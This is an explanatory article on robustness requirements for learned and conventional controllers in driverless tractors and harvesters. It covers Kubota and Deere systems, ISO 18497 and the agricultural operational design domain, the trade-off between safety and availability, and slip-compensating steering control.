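# Robustness requirements for AI controllers in autonomous tractors and harvesters

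## How driverless tractors and harvesters are controlled

A driverless tractor or harvester does field work, such as tilling, sowing or reaping, with nobody in the cab. Satellite positioning gives its location, onboard computers set the steering and speed, and cameras, radar or laser scanners check the surroundings for people and obstacles. A person still prepares the job and supervises it from the edge of the field or through a phone or tablet.

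Driverless tractors and harvesters grew out of automatic steering for tractors with a driver on board. Kubota, a Japanese manufacturer, planned its development in three steps: automatic steering with the farmer aboard, unmanned work with the farmer watching from nearby, and unmanned work under remote monitoring. According to the Government of Japan (2025), in 2017 Kubota introduced a tractor that could work with no one on board, and by 2024 it had shipped around 700 machines of its unmanned series, which also includes rice transplanters and combine harvesters. The American manufacturer John Deere presented a driverless version of its 8R tractor in January 2022.

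Driverless tractors and harvesters often run some learned software. A learned controller is control software whose behaviour engineers fitted, wholly or partly, to data or trial runs instead of writing it by hand. An engineer can read a hand-written steering rule and work out what it will do on a slope, but can rarely do this with a neural network (a program with a very large number of numerical settings, which training adjusts automatically). It therefore matters a good deal which jobs the learned software does.

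### One pass across a field

The user maps the field before the tractor works it alone. With the MR series, which Kubota will sell in Japan from April 2027, the user drives once around the outermost edge of the field, and the tractor stores the shape and plots its route from it (Kubota, 2026). In AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025), Michael Porter, a Deere manager for large tractors and tillage, describes a similar procedure, in which a customer pulls into a field he has already mapped, adjusts the tool, leaves the field and lets the machine till it alone.

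Satellite positioning with an ordinary receiver can be wrong by metres, which is too inaccurate for a tractor to follow a crop row. Farm machines therefore use real-time kinematic (RTK) positioning, in which a reference station at a known location supplies corrections that reduce the error to a few centimetres. John Deere (2022) claimed an accuracy of less than an inch for the 8R. Sensors on the wheels and steering axle measure wheel speed and steering angle.

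The steering computer compares the tractor's measured position with the planned line. If the tractor is 5 cm too far to the left, the computer turns the front wheels slightly to the right. The next measurement might show an error of 3 cm, so the computer makes a smaller correction. Engineers call this cycle of sensing, deciding and acting a closed loop, because each action changes the next measurement. The loop can correct for disturbances, which are influences the controller does not choose, such as wheel slip or a side slope, without identifying what caused the tractor to drift. It does need correct and timely measurements, because the computer will steer the tractor to the wrong place if the measured position is wrong.

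Some of Kubota's tractors use a more elaborate version of this, called model predictive control (MPC). According to Kubota's *Unmanned Automated Agricultural Machinery*, the software uses an equation of the tractor's motion to estimate its track towards the planned path, selects the best track by optimisation, and from that determines how far to turn the steering wheel. It repeats the calculation as the tractor moves. Looking ahead helps on curved paths and across a wide range of speeds. Front and rear implements also change the steering load and weight balance. Kubota designed the equation so that these differences should not affect the steering, but it publishes no error figures with that claim.

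Separate control loops manage speed and the implement (the tool that the tractor pulls or carries), for example by holding a cultivator at a set depth. Kubota's tractors exchange data with their implements through ISOBUS, an international standard for such connections. Deere's app lets the farmer change speed and depth remotely.

Driverless tractors also detect people and obstacles as they work. Joe Liefer, a Deere project manager, said in DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (2023) that when the 8R's video processing unit detects something in front of the machine, it sends a request to stop, which the tractor then carries out. The unit takes about 100 milliseconds to classify an image. At 10 km/h, the tractor travels 28 cm in that time, before braking begins.

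### Where the learned software sits

Learned software can do three jobs on a farm machine: interpret sensor data (perception), steer and set the speed (motion control), and adjust the tools that cut, till or thresh (control of the work process).

Machine learning is now common in perception. Deere's 2022 8R tractor had six pairs of stereo cameras, which measure distance by comparing two views. A neural network labelled every pixel of their images, and the tractor kept moving or stopped based on the result. Deere's second kit, announced in February 2025, has 16 cameras on the cab roof (John Deere, 2025). For an orchard tractor, Deere added lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, to deal with the dense canopies, according to John Deere's *Autonomy will support Deere customers across agriculture, construction, and commercial landscaping* (2025). Kubota's earlier unmanned tractor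 used a laser scanner and ultrasonic sonar. Its MR series has five cameras with learned image recognition to detect people and five radars to detect obstacles, a combination that Kubota says reduces unnecessary stops.

A single machine can use both learned and hand-written detection. *Development of an Unmanned Autonomous Combine Harvester*, a technical note from the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes a Kubota combine (a harvester that cuts and threshes in one pass) that has to detect people and vehicles in the crop without reacting to the crop itself, weeds or birds. It detects people using four cameras and learned image recognition, and vehicles using radar and a hand-written rule. Metal reflects radar more strongly than plants do, so Kubota's engineers set a high threshold and the machine ignores any reflection below it.

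Autonomous tractors usually appear to combine a learned perception system with a conventional steering controller. Deere's 2025 kit is the clearest example. It adds cameras to tractors built from model year 2020 onwards and works with AutoPath and AutoTrac Turn Automation, guidance products that Deere's customers already used with a driver in the cab. Kubota's MPC steering is also conventional engineering, based on a motion equation. However, Kubota describes MPC on "some" tractors without saying whether those models also have the learned cameras, and Deere does not publish how AutoTrac works internally. Neither company claims in these documents that a neural network steers the tractor, and learned steering is probably still mostly limited to research. A learned perception system that can stop the tractor is still part of its control, and its mistakes have physical consequences.

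The work process is harder to classify. Kubota's combine measures crop height with lidar and automatically adjusts the ground speed and the height and position of the reel, the rotating frame that sweeps stalks towards the knife. Kubota says this copes with rice and wheat that have fallen over by up to 60 degrees. Its engineers mention no learning in their description of this step. Deere's X9 and S7 combines, which have an operator in the cab, automate more. The operator enters acceptable values for lost grain, broken grain and foreign material, and the system adjusts the fan speed, rotor speed and three clearances to meet them, as the Latvian news site LASI.LV reports in *"John Deere" paziņo par turpmākiem atjauninājumiem X9 un S7 kombainiem*. Another function sets the ground speed from crop height and biomass, which it estimates from satellite images and cab cameras. The two functions will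 work together in the 2027 models. How much of this is learned is unclear from the report. Estimating biomass from images is a typical use of machine learning, but hand-written rules could equally adjust the settings.

Driverless products are still few and limited in scope. Deere's kit covers only tillage, and Deere released it after five years of work with test customers. In *Deere's Autonomous Tillage Still a Work in Progress* (Reichenberger, 2025), Deere's technology chief, Jahmy Hindman, said that a wider release was coming but that farmers should not expect it to expand quickly. Tillage is a relatively low-risk place to start because there is no standing crop to damage or to hide a person. Kubota's MR series does eight types of unmanned work, including seeding, fertilising and weeding between rows. However, it has only two unmanned models, of 100 and 105 horsepower, and Kubota has no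 plans to sell it outside Japan.

### Hazards and losses of quality

A Deere manual for guidance systems, which ManualsOnline reproduces, gives a good idea of what the driver contributes to safety. It makes the operator responsible for the machine's path at all times. He must take the wheel to avoid bystanders and field hazards, and must stop when poor visibility prevents him from identifying people ahead. Without a driver, these duties pass to the machine and to whoever supervises it from a distance. The main hazards are these:

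- Running over a person. Someone may be standing, working or lying in the path of the tractor or its implement, possibly hidden by the crop.
- Leaving the field. A wrong position or a faulty map can take the machine onto a road or into a ditch. Deere's software continuously checks the position against a geofence, a stored boundary that the tractor must not cross.
- Overturning. Steep side slopes, soft edges and fast turns can all tip a tractor, especially with a heavy implement raised.
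- Contact with moving tools. Knives, tines and drive shafts can injure someone while the machine stands still, so stopping the wheels is not enough. When Kubota's combine detects a person, it suspends the harvesting work as well as its own movement.

Failures that only reduce the quality of the work cost the farmer money but injure no one. For example, a weeding tractor that runs 10 cm off its line cuts out the crop, and a combine with the wrong settings leaves grain on the ground or breaks it. These failures need different requirements from safety failures, because a farmer can accept an average grain loss of a few per cent, but nobody would accept an average number of people struck. The same fault can cause either kind of failure. A steering error that ruins a row in the middle of the field may put a wheel over the bank at its edge.

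None of these hazards requires a broken part. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) uses the term "hazardous function" for a machine activity that can cause harm, and gives propulsion as an example that is dangerous even in normal operation. Stopping for a person is instead a safety function, ISO's term for a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk.

### The vocabulary of ISO 18497

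That document is the first part of ISO 18497:2024, the international standard for automated farm machinery, which replaced a single-volume edition of 2018. Part 1 contains the design principles and vocabulary, Part 2 covers systems that protect against obstacles, Part 3 covers autonomous operating zones (the areas where a machine may work without an operator and which it must not leave), and Part 4 covers verification and validation. The series uses three terms for automation. A "partially automated" machine has some automated functions, but an operator remains in control during the whole operating cycle, as when a tractor holds an implement at a height that the driver has chosen. On a "semi-autonomous" machine, automated functions run without operator interaction for part of the cycle, and on an "autonomous" one they do so for all of it. Preparing and programming the machine beforehand does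 not count as operator interaction, but giving it information to deal with an exception does, so a tractor may not count as autonomous if a person has to clear its stops by tablet. ISO states that none of the terms is a level or category of machine. Its committee chose not to use the six levels of automation that SAE J3016 defines for road vehicles, because it judged that farm machines and their functions vary too widely for such labels to determine what protection a machine needs. More detailed standards for particular machines are meant to do that. The definitions also do not distinguish learned from hand-written software. "Automatic" means that a function follows defined rules, and according to a note, artificial intelligence can be part of such a function.

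### The Monarch dispute

The standard concerns machines "used in a specified way", but buyer and seller can disagree about what that way is, as a dispute in the United States illustrates. Monarch Tractor, a Californian start-up, advertised its electric tractor, the MK-V, as driver-optional. In the autumn of 2025 an Idaho dealer, Burks Tractor, sued the company after paying more than $750,000 for ten of the tractors. According to Pleasanton Weekly (2026), the complaint alleges that Monarch's sales team admitted, verbally and in writing, that the tractors' autonomy was limited and that they could not work autonomously indoors. Two dealers in Washington State sued in December. *Monarch Overhyped 'Driver-Optional' Tractors, Ex-Dealer Says* (Adlin, 2025) quotes one of them as claiming that the tractors "were unable to operate in the autonomous manner represented".

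Monarch's lawyers denied the allegations in all three cases, then withdrew because the company had stopped paying them. In March 2026, Pleasanton Weekly reported deadlines for mediation and motions running into September but no ruling on the claims. By then the business was shutting down. Thorpe, citing press reports and patent transfers, writes in *Caterpillar Absorbs Tech Stack from Struggling Autonomy Startup Monarch Tractor* that Monarch's technology went to Caterpillar, the construction equipment manufacturer. Neither company had publicly named Caterpillar as the buyer.

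Monarch's chief executive, Praveen Penmetsa, declined to discuss the lawsuits but defended the technology in AgFunderNews' *Monarch Tractor CEO—‘We should have pivoted harder and faster’*. He pointed to more than 500 machines in use, over 130,000 hours of work by customers, and driverless operation in jobs such as pushing feed on dairy farms. The hours include use with a driver, so they are weak evidence of how well the tractors work without one. More informatively, he said that different farms have different "operating domains" and that each one took a huge amount of effort to automate.

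If that is right, the tractors may have worked without a driver on some farms and failed on others, and both sides could be describing real experiences. Whether the company kept its promise would then depend on which operating conditions the promise covered. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain (ODD). Kubota's announcement of the MR series is more specific than "driver-optional" because it lists the eight types of work and gives a maximum slope of 10 degrees for field crops. It also mentions requirements for the field's shape and dimensions but doesn't specify them, and it sets no limits for rain, dust or darkness, all of which can affect a camera.

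## What robustness means for a farm machine's controller

Kubota's slope limit of 10 degrees tells a buyer where the MR series may work, but not how accurately it will steer there or what it will do if it meets a steeper bank. A robustness requirement has to cover all of this. It has two parts:

1. Inside a stated set of conditions, W, the closed loop meets a stated requirement, R, with at least a stated probability.
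2. When conditions leave W, the machine detects this and reaches a safe state within a stated time. A safe state is a condition of the machine in which the risk is acceptable, often but not always standstill.

Suppose a manufacturer claims its tractor "stays within 5 cm of its line". Without W, the claim may hold only on dry, level stubble, so a farmer with wet clay on a hillside learns nothing from it. A claim that gives W but no R, such as "works on slopes of up to 10 degrees", may mean only that the tractor won't tip over. Without a probability, the claim could mean "always", which no test can establish, or "usually", which a tractor that fails on four passes out of ten would satisfy.

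The probability has to hold for each combination of conditions in W, including unfavourable ones such as a steep, wet slope. Testing enough of these combinations is a separate problem.

The definition needs its second part because W never contains every condition the machine might meet. Rain may start, or the tractor may drive from firm ground into a wet hollow. A driver would see this and slow down, but a driverless machine needs a way to detect the change.

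### Bounded disturbances and bounded errors

Control engineers have long had precise ideas of robustness, and two are useful here. A steering loop has robust stability if its errors die away for every soil, tyre and load in the stated range. It has a bounded response if a disturbance of limited size can only cause an error of limited size.

A simplified tractor shows how the two fit together. Suppose that it is e metres off its line, that the steering reduces this error at a rate of k × e metres per second, and that slope and wheel slip push the tractor sideways at no more than D metres per second. The error after t seconds then satisfies

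|e(t)| ≤ |e(0)| · exp(−k·t) + D/k

The first term is what remains of the starting error, e(0). With k = 0.5, a tractor that starts 30 cm off its line has 1.5 cm of that error left after six seconds. The second term is the error that the disturbance can sustain. If the tractor drifts at up to 2 cm per second, the second term is 4 cm.

On slippery soil the front wheels grip less, so the same steering angle corrects the error more slowly. If k falls to 0.2, the loop is still stable, but the sustained error can reach 10 cm. A tractor with a 5 cm limit would therefore pass on firm soil and could fail on wet soil, even with no broken parts. Raising k helps only up to a point, because real steering reacts with a delay, and strong corrections based on old measurements make the tractor weave from side to side.

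The worst-case bound is certain to hold as long as the drift stays below D and k stays in its range. Nobody can guarantee those limits in a real field, so there the bound holds only with some probability. The approach also suits steering better than person detection, because steering errors usually grow gradually with the disturbance, while a little more dust can make a detector miss someone it would otherwise have found. A requirement for detection therefore has to rely much more on the measured probability of success.

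### What robustness is not

High average accuracy can hide poor performance in particular conditions. ARRNet's *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), from a British network on the regulation of farm robots, has testers vary the distance, angle, lighting, type of object and how much of it is hidden, but the score is the number of successful detections divided by the number of trials. A robot that detected people in all of 90 daylight trials and in 5 of 10 trials at dusk would score 95%. If W includes dusk, the relevant figure is 50%. Varying the conditions is still useful if testers report the results for each condition separately. *REDA* (Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for validating person detection under variable environmental conditions.

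Reliability concerns whether parts keep working. A camera can run for ten years without a fault and still fail to show a person standing in front of a low sun. Conversely, a tractor can lose a wheel sensor and still hold its line using the others. If W includes the loss of that sensor, the tractor is robust to it even though the sensor was unreliable.

Adaptation, in which a controller changes its own settings during work, can make a tractor more robust, but it can also make it less so. A steering controller might learn on slippery soil to turn the wheels further for the same error. When the tractor reaches the firm headland (the strip at the end of the field where it turns), those larger corrections could make it weave until the controller adapts again. Whether the tractor is robust depends on how large the error gets during that transition.

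Functional safety is freedom from unacceptable risk caused by faults in the control system. For example, if a wire in the stop circuit breaks, the tractor should still stop. ISO 25119 uses performance levels to specify how dependable such a function must be. Functional safety doesn't cover the quality of the work, so a tractor can meet its required level and still wander 20 cm off its line whenever the soil is wet.

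ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. They arise from what the standard calls a functional insufficiency, which means that the function as designed can't handle the situation. On a farm, a working camera system could mistake a person in straw-coloured clothes for part of the crop. ISO 21448 divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers then try to make the known hazardous situations safe and to discover the unknown ones. Discovery is slow in farming. *Field Trials and Evaluation Methods for Sensors used in Perception Systems* (Krause, Röttgermann and colleagues, 2024), which applies SOTIF to farm machinery, points out that the seasons limit when experiments can take place. A developer who misses the wheat harvest may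 have to wait a year for the next one.

Robustness overlaps with SOTIF more than with the other notions, but it is broader because it can also include sensor faults and losses of quality that endanger nobody.

SOTIF is also relevant to the second part of the definition, because a machine has to recognise when its sensors are no longer good enough. Lee, Schätzle and colleagues (2024), in *Image quality safety model for the safety of the intended functionality*, built a monitor that estimates how confidently a farm machine's camera can perform a particular detection task safely. If the confidence falls below a threshold, the monitor can alert the operator or trigger another action. Its validation accuracy was about 90%, which is promising for research but weak as the only protection for a bystander. That figure also combines two very different errors, approving an unusable image and rejecting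 a good one.

### Stating the conditions: the agricultural ODD

The obvious source for W is the machine's operational design domain (ODD). Carmakers already use ODDs to limit the number of situations they must test. In January 2025, Happich, Grever and Schöning proposed an agricultural equivalent in *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy*. The manufacturer would define it for each machine, and engineers would use the same description to design the functions, choose realistic scenarios and test the sensors. It would also support the risk analysis and help settle questions of liability, which matter when one company makes the tractor and another the implement.

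Happich and colleagues explain why a list of conditions that affect detection, if written for cars, does not suit farm machines. A field under tillage has little or no vegetation, while a harvester works in a standing crop. Dry straw and soil produce dust, and humid conditions bring mud, droplets and fog. A working group at VDMA, the German machinery manufacturers' association, was therefore drawing up a list for agriculture, with attributes such as crop type, soil condition and field topology (the shape of the land). Happich and colleagues found no standardised framework for an agricultural operational design domain (ODD), so the group had no agreed format to start from.

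The most detailed proposal since then came in November 2025 from Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*. Happich and Schöning were co-authors, and the first two authors work for CLAAS E-Systems, part of a German manufacturer of harvesters. Their framework sorts the attributes into four categories:

- Process: the work itself and how it changes the field, for example when a cutter bar reduces the crop height from 70 cm to 20 cm.
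- Scenery: soil, crop, slope and fixed surroundings.
- Environment: weather, light, dust and network coverage.
- Dynamic objects: people, animals and other machines.

The operational design domain (ODD) excludes anything the developer doesn't list. Once the developer lists an attribute, the ODD includes all its variants unless the developer restricts them. For example, listing "humans" includes children and people carrying umbrellas.

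Felske and colleagues demonstrate the method with a simplified example of a tractor that cultivates stubble fields. Their first set of operating limits allows work at any hour, anywhere in Europe, if no rain or snow is falling, with stubble height and working depth both limited to 15 cm. They then invent scenarios to find any that the machine could not handle. After considering a field in the foothills of the Alps, they limit the slope to 10%. After considering a snow-covered field, which the first version allowed because it banned only falling snow, they exclude snow-covered and frozen ground. They also set a minimum visibility of 50 m because of dense fog, and reduce the area to Germany because of the difficulty of collecting data for the whole continent. The process ends when no further scenario requires a change. Developers should then also test how the machine behaves outside the limits.

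The example is less convincing when it excludes people 2 m or taller from the ODD because the imagined software might mistake a very tall person for a tree. A farmer can decide not to cultivate a steep field, but can't ensure that no tall person walks into a field. The machine can't enforce the limit either, since it would have to recognise the person it mistakes for a tree. Excluding a condition makes a machine safer only if someone can prevent the condition or the machine can detect it. Otherwise the hazard can still occur, but the specification no longer covers it.

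Felske and colleagues still found no standardised framework or shared understanding of how to define an agricultural ODD, ten months after the first proposal. The industry bodies do not seem to have closed this gap since:

- VDMA's news and publications page, VDMA's *Agricultural Machinery*, in a version from early 2026, lists a meeting on autonomy, cybersecurity and AI but no ODD document.
- The Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF), in AEF's *Autonomy in Agriculture (AUT)*, describes its autonomy project as work on interoperability, so that tractors and implements of different brands can operate together. It leaves safety and sensor tests to other initiatives.
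- ISO has a proposal for a safety standard on autonomous soil-working machinery, ISO/NP 26604-1. It probably grew out of a draft that a European industry group planned to deliver to ISO in 2025, according to VDMA (2024). Voting on the proposal closed on 4 May 2026, and the project entry from ISO shows no later stage.
- A fifth part of ISO 18497 is also on the working group's list in LVS's *ISO/TC 23/SC 19/WG 8*, a page from the Latvian standards body, but only as a preliminary item whose subject is "open".

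The soil-working proposal would be the most useful of these, but it covers only tilling, mechanical weeding and levelling, not harvesting. ISO also excludes "partially or fully self-evolving behavior", a term close to one the EU's Machinery Regulation uses for behaviour produced by machine learning. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether the term covers a neural network that no longer changes after sale. If it does, the standard would not apply to learned person detection, the most common use of machine learning on these tractors.

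### A sample requirement for a tractor

Until a standard format exists, manufacturers have to write their own. The table gives an example for a tractor that cultivates stubble. The limits for slope, visibility and working depth follow the example by Felske and colleagues, and the other values are illustrative.

| Element | Sample requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | Pull a 3 m cultivator through cereal stubble, at a depth of up to 15 cm |
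| Soil | Loam with 10–30% water by volume in the top 15 cm; no snow or frost |
| Slope | Up to 10% in any direction |
| Speed | 4–10 km/h |
| Visibility | At least 50 m, with no rain or snow falling |
| Error limit | The tractor stays within 10 cm of its planned line throughout a 100 m pass |
| Probability | At least 99% of passes, for every permitted combination of soil, slope, speed and visibility |
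| Unnecessary stops | No more than one in ten hours of work inside the range |
| Leaving the range | Detection within 1 second, standstill within 3 seconds, and a message to the supervisor |

An engineer can check each line. At 10 km/h the tractor covers 2.8 m in the second allowed for detection. Braking at 2 metres per second squared would take another 1.4 seconds and 1.9 m, so the tractor would stop within about 5 m and meet the three-second limit. Slope units also matter, because a 10% slope is about 6 degrees, while Kubota's limit of 10 degrees is nearly 18%.

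Soil moisture is the hardest limit to enforce. The farmer can measure it before work starts, but a tractor doesn't usually measure it while driving, and one field can contain both dry and wet patches. The designer could use wheel slip as a substitute. If the wheels turn at 10 km/h and satellite positioning shows the tractor moving at 8 km/h, the slip is 20%. The requirement could set a slip limit at which the tractor has to stop. Slip also rises on slopes and when the cultivator digs deeper, so the tractor would sometimes stop on soil that is dry enough. Even so, a slip limit is more useful than a precise moisture limit, because the tractor can check slip while driving.

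The 99% applies only to the quality of the work. Detecting people needs a separate requirement with a far stricter probability.

### Three hard cases

Whether a tractor that stops at every dust cloud is robust depends on W. If W requires at least 50 m of visibility and the cloud reduces it to 30 m, the tractor is outside W and is right to stop. If visibility is 80 m, the stop is a failure under the first part of the definition, provided that R includes getting the work done. The sample requirement limits unnecessary stops because otherwise a tractor that never moved would meet every safety requirement. The manufacturer could make every stop for dust correct by excluding all dust from W, but a cultivator raises dust on dry soil, so the tractor could not be used on many of the days when farmers most want it.

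A harvester may detect every person and stay inside the field but lose 6% of the grain in damp crop, when the farmer's limit is 3%. At a yield of 8 tonnes per hectare, the excess loss is 240 kg per hectare. The harvester is robust with respect to its safety requirement but not its quality requirement, and calling it "robust" without naming the requirement hides the difference. The two requirements may also need different ranges of operating conditions. Felske and colleagues allow for this by dividing an operational design domain (ODD) into smaller ones, for instance one for driving and one for controlling the implement. In their wheat example, grain moisture and humidity limit harvesting, while visibility limits driving. The machine can then respond differently when it leaves each range. Dense fog may require a stop, but for damp grain it might be enough to slow down or ask the supervisor.

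The third case is a range so narrow that the machine hardly ever works. A manufacturer could restrict its tractor to dry, level fields in full daylight and truthfully report a success rate of 99.9%. The two-part definition allows this because it takes W as given. A buyer therefore also needs to know the coverage, which is the percentage of the farm's required working hours that fall inside W. If W covers 60% of those hours and the tractor works for 95% of the time inside it, the farmer gets 57% of the hours needed. The tractor restricted to dry, level fields might have a coverage of 10%, and a higher success rate would hardly make it more useful.

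### Safety against availability

Availability is the share of time that a machine can work when it is needed. It often conflicts with safety because the same setting affects both. A person detector scores each image, and the tractor stops if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold means the detector misses fewer people, but it also makes the tractor stop for more shadows, posts and weeds.

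Even a low rate of false alarms can stop a tractor often. A tractor that analyses ten images a second analyses 360,000 in a ten-hour day. One false alarm per 10,000 images would cause up to 36 stops, and if a supervisor needed five minutes to clear each one, the tractor could stand still for three hours. Frequent stops can also make the machine less safe, since a supervisor who has cleared thirty false alarms may not look closely at the next.

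Engineers can reduce the conflict without changing the threshold. For example, the tractor could stop only after three successive images show a person. This would remove many false alarms but delay the reaction by 0.2 seconds, in which time a tractor at 10 km/h travels another 56 cm. The tractor could also slow down when one image shows a person and stop only if the next ones confirm it. A second type of sensor, such as radar alongside a camera, can help more because the two tend to make different mistakes, but it adds cost and parts that can fail.

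A day of false stops may cost a farmer little in a quiet month and a great deal when rain is due on a ripe crop. AGCO, an American manufacturer of farm machinery, says in a statement published by AEF that climate change is shortening the best periods for fieldwork and that autonomous vehicles will have to run around the clock without intervention. Manufacturers and farmers therefore face pressure to raise the threshold when the machines are busiest. This is a good reason to fix the limit for missed people first and accept whatever availability results, because the farmer can weigh lost hours against the price of the machine, but someone walking across the field has no say in that decision.

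## Steering on changing soil and slopes

The sample requirement above limits the tractor's error to 10 cm on slopes of up to 10%, even if the soil changes during a pass.

### How the ground changes a tractor's response

A tractor turns because the ground pushes sideways on its front tyres. On a road this push is fairly predictable, but soft soil deforms under the tyre. *Koopman Operator Framework for Modeling and Control of Off-Road Vehicle* (2026) explains that steering and traction forces then depend strongly on the soil, wheel load and slip, and that standard road-vehicle models predict these forces poorly.

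Slip has two forms. Wheel slip is the share of a driven wheel's turning speed that does not become forward speed. Side slip is the angle between the direction a wheel points and the direction it moves. A tractor with a side slip of 3° drifts about 5 cm sideways for every metre it travels.

On a side slope, gravity pulls the tractor downhill, and the tyres must slip slightly sideways to resist. Suppose a 5-tonne tractor's tyres together produce 100,000 newtons of sideways force per radian of side slip, an assumed value for soft soil. A 10% slope pulls the tractor sideways with about 4,900 newtons, so it slips at an angle of 2.8°. If rain halves this force per radian, the angle doubles to 5.6°.

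Moisture matters most on clay, which is strong when dry and slippery when wet, whereas sand gets its strength mainly from friction between the grains. Lower tyre pressure spreads the load over a larger area and usually improves grip on soft soil, but it makes the tyre walls more flexible, so the tractor may respond less sharply on firm ground. An implement's pull shifts weight from the front axle to the rear, which leaves the front tyres with less grip for steering. If the implement pulls off centre, it also turns the tractor.

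In *A Predictive Control Strategy to Offset-Point Tracking for Agricultural Mobile Robots* (2026), Ngnepiepaye Wembe, Rousseau and colleagues measured how the implement affected a field robot swerving around an obstacle. The mean error during the swerve was about 44% higher with a cultivator than with a weeder that worked closer to the surface.

### The offset on a side slope

A simple model shows what side slip does to the steering. Let y be the tractor's distance from its line, ψ its heading relative to the line, β the side slip angle, v the speed, L the distance between the axles and δ the steering angle. For small angles in radians,

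dy/dt = v(ψ + β)

dψ/dt = (v/L)·δ

The controller steers against both the distance and the heading error:

δ = −k_y·y − k_ψ·ψ

Once the tractor has settled, neither y nor ψ changes. The second equation then requires δ = 0, and the first requires ψ = −β, which means that the tractor points slightly uphill to cancel its drift. Putting both into the third equation gives the steady offset:

y = k_ψ·β / k_y

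With β = 3° (0.052 radians), k_ψ = 1.2 and k_y = 0.4 per metre, the tractor runs about 16 cm to the side of its line for as long as the slope lasts. Speed and wheelbase cancel out, so slowing down reduces this offset only if it also reduces the slip.

A larger k_y would reduce the offset, but it also makes the tractor weave. The usual measure of weaving is the damping ratio, which is 0 if the tractor weaves indefinitely and 1 if it returns to its line without overshooting. In this model it equals k_ψ / (2√(k_y·L)). With a wheelbase of 2.42 m, the assumed settings give 0.61. Reducing the offset to 4 cm would require a k_y of 1.6 per metre, which would lower the damping ratio to 0.30. The delay in a real steering system would make the weaving worse.

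The controller can instead use an estimate of the slip, β̂, and steer according to ψ + β̂. The offset then depends only on the error in the estimate. If that error is 0.5°, the offset is 2.6 cm.

The model assumes the front and rear wheels slip by the same angle. Ngnepiepaye Wembe and colleagues use a separate angle for each axle. If the front wheels slip by 1° more than the rear ones, the tractor in the example runs another 4 cm off its line.

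The offset also appears on real tractors. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, tested eight controllers on a Technical University of Munich research tractor, driving it along curved lanes on a sloping field. None of the controllers stored past errors or measured the slope, and the tractor drifted sideways with all eight. The error in each lane depended on which way the tractor crossed the slope.

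### Integral action and slip estimation

The oldest remedy is integral action. The controller adds up the error over time and steers further as the sum grows:

δ = −k_y·y − k_ψ·ψ − k_i·∫y dt

The sum stops changing only when y is zero, so the controller can remove the offset without a measurement or estimate of the slip. The sum is the only value it learns. The offset is certain to disappear if the slip is constant, the steering stays below its mechanical limit and the loop is stable. In the simple model, the loop is stable if k_i is less than v·k_ψ·k_y/L, which is about 0.2 for the assumed tractor at 1 m/s. A delay in the steering lowers this limit on k_i.

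Integral action works less well when the slip changes. After the tractor turns round at the end of the field, the slope pulls it to the opposite side, but the stored sum still corrects for the old direction. Until that sum decays, the tractor drifts towards an offset of up to 31 cm, twice the offset without integral action. Engineers can reset the sum during the turn, or add a steering correction based on the tractor's measured roll, the angle at which it leans. Oksanen suggests either an integrator or a roll-based term for accurate work on slopes.

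A slip estimator, or observer, responds more directly. It predicts the tractor's movement from its speed and steering angle, compares the prediction with the satellite position, and continually adjusts its estimates of two slip angles to make them agree. The controller then steers to counter the estimated slip. The theory behind the controller treats the estimates as the true values, which is reasonable only if they settle much faster than the steering loop, as Ngnepiepaye Wembe and colleagues assume.

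One test compared a robot's steering with slip estimation switched on and off. The robot drove at 1 m/s on grass damp from light rain, with the implement raised. The median error in three curves was 3 to 5 cm with slip estimation and 6 to 14 cm without it.

### Robust and adaptive control

Robust control relies on an assumed limit on slip, like the earlier worst-case bound, instead of learning the slip. If side slip never exceeds 3°, the simple controller above guarantees a steady offset of no more than 16 cm, so it would meet a 20 cm requirement but not a 10 cm one.

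*Robust Tube-based Decentralized Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of an Autonomous Tractor-Trailer System* (Kayacan, Kayacan and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller for a small tractor and trailer. The software plans with a simplified model that leaves out disturbances and the tractor's effect on the trailer. It then adds a steering correction proportional to the difference between the plan and the machine's actual movement. In theory, this keeps the machine inside a "tube" around the plan, provided that everything the model leaves out stays within known limits. The tractor and trailer tracked their path accurately on a bumpy grass field, but this test doesn't show that the limits hold on other fields.

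*Towards Agrobots* (Kayacan, Kayacan and colleagues, 2021) describes an early adaptive controller that ran on 2011 software and steered a small New Holland tractor. It combined a conventional controller with a fuzzy neural network, a network built from "if–then" rules with adjustable settings. The software treated each correction by the conventional controller as the network's error and adjusted the network to reduce that error. On a figure-of-eight path, the conventional controller did most of the steering during the first lap, and the network took over after about two minutes.

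The mean square of the lateral error fell by 30%, from 0.2575 with the conventional controller alone to 0.1803 with the network added. The typical error fell by only 16%, from 51 cm to 42 cm if the figures are in square metres. Kayacan and colleagues concede that better tuning could also have improved the conventional controller.

They also prove that the learning error reaches zero in a finite time. The proof assumes that the network's inputs, the steering command and the rates at which they change stay within known limits, but a safety engineer would want the proof to establish those limits too. To stop the steering from chattering, they replaced an abrupt switching rule in the theory with a smoother one, so the exact result does not directly apply to the software that steered the tractor. The result also concerns how fast the tractor turns, so it does not limit how far the tractor can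 stray from the line.

### Predictive control with a learned model

Model predictive control, which some Kubota tractors use, depends on how well its equation of motion fits the soil. One way to improve the fit is to learn a few of the equation's coefficients during work. *Learning in Centralized Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Kayacan, Kayacan and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that did this for a tractor and trailer with three coefficients, one for wheel slip and two for side slip. The software kept each coefficient between 0.25 and 1, where 1 meant no slip, and then planned three seconds ahead. The mean error on straight lines was 6.4 cm for the tractor and 3.6 cm for the trailer, but on curves it rose to 50 cm and 42 cm.

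The side slip coefficients in this model multiply the steering angles, so they have no effect when the wheels point straight ahead. The model therefore can't represent a tractor that slides downhill while driving straight. A straight pass also provides almost no information about the coefficients, so a poor estimate may show up only when the tractor turns.

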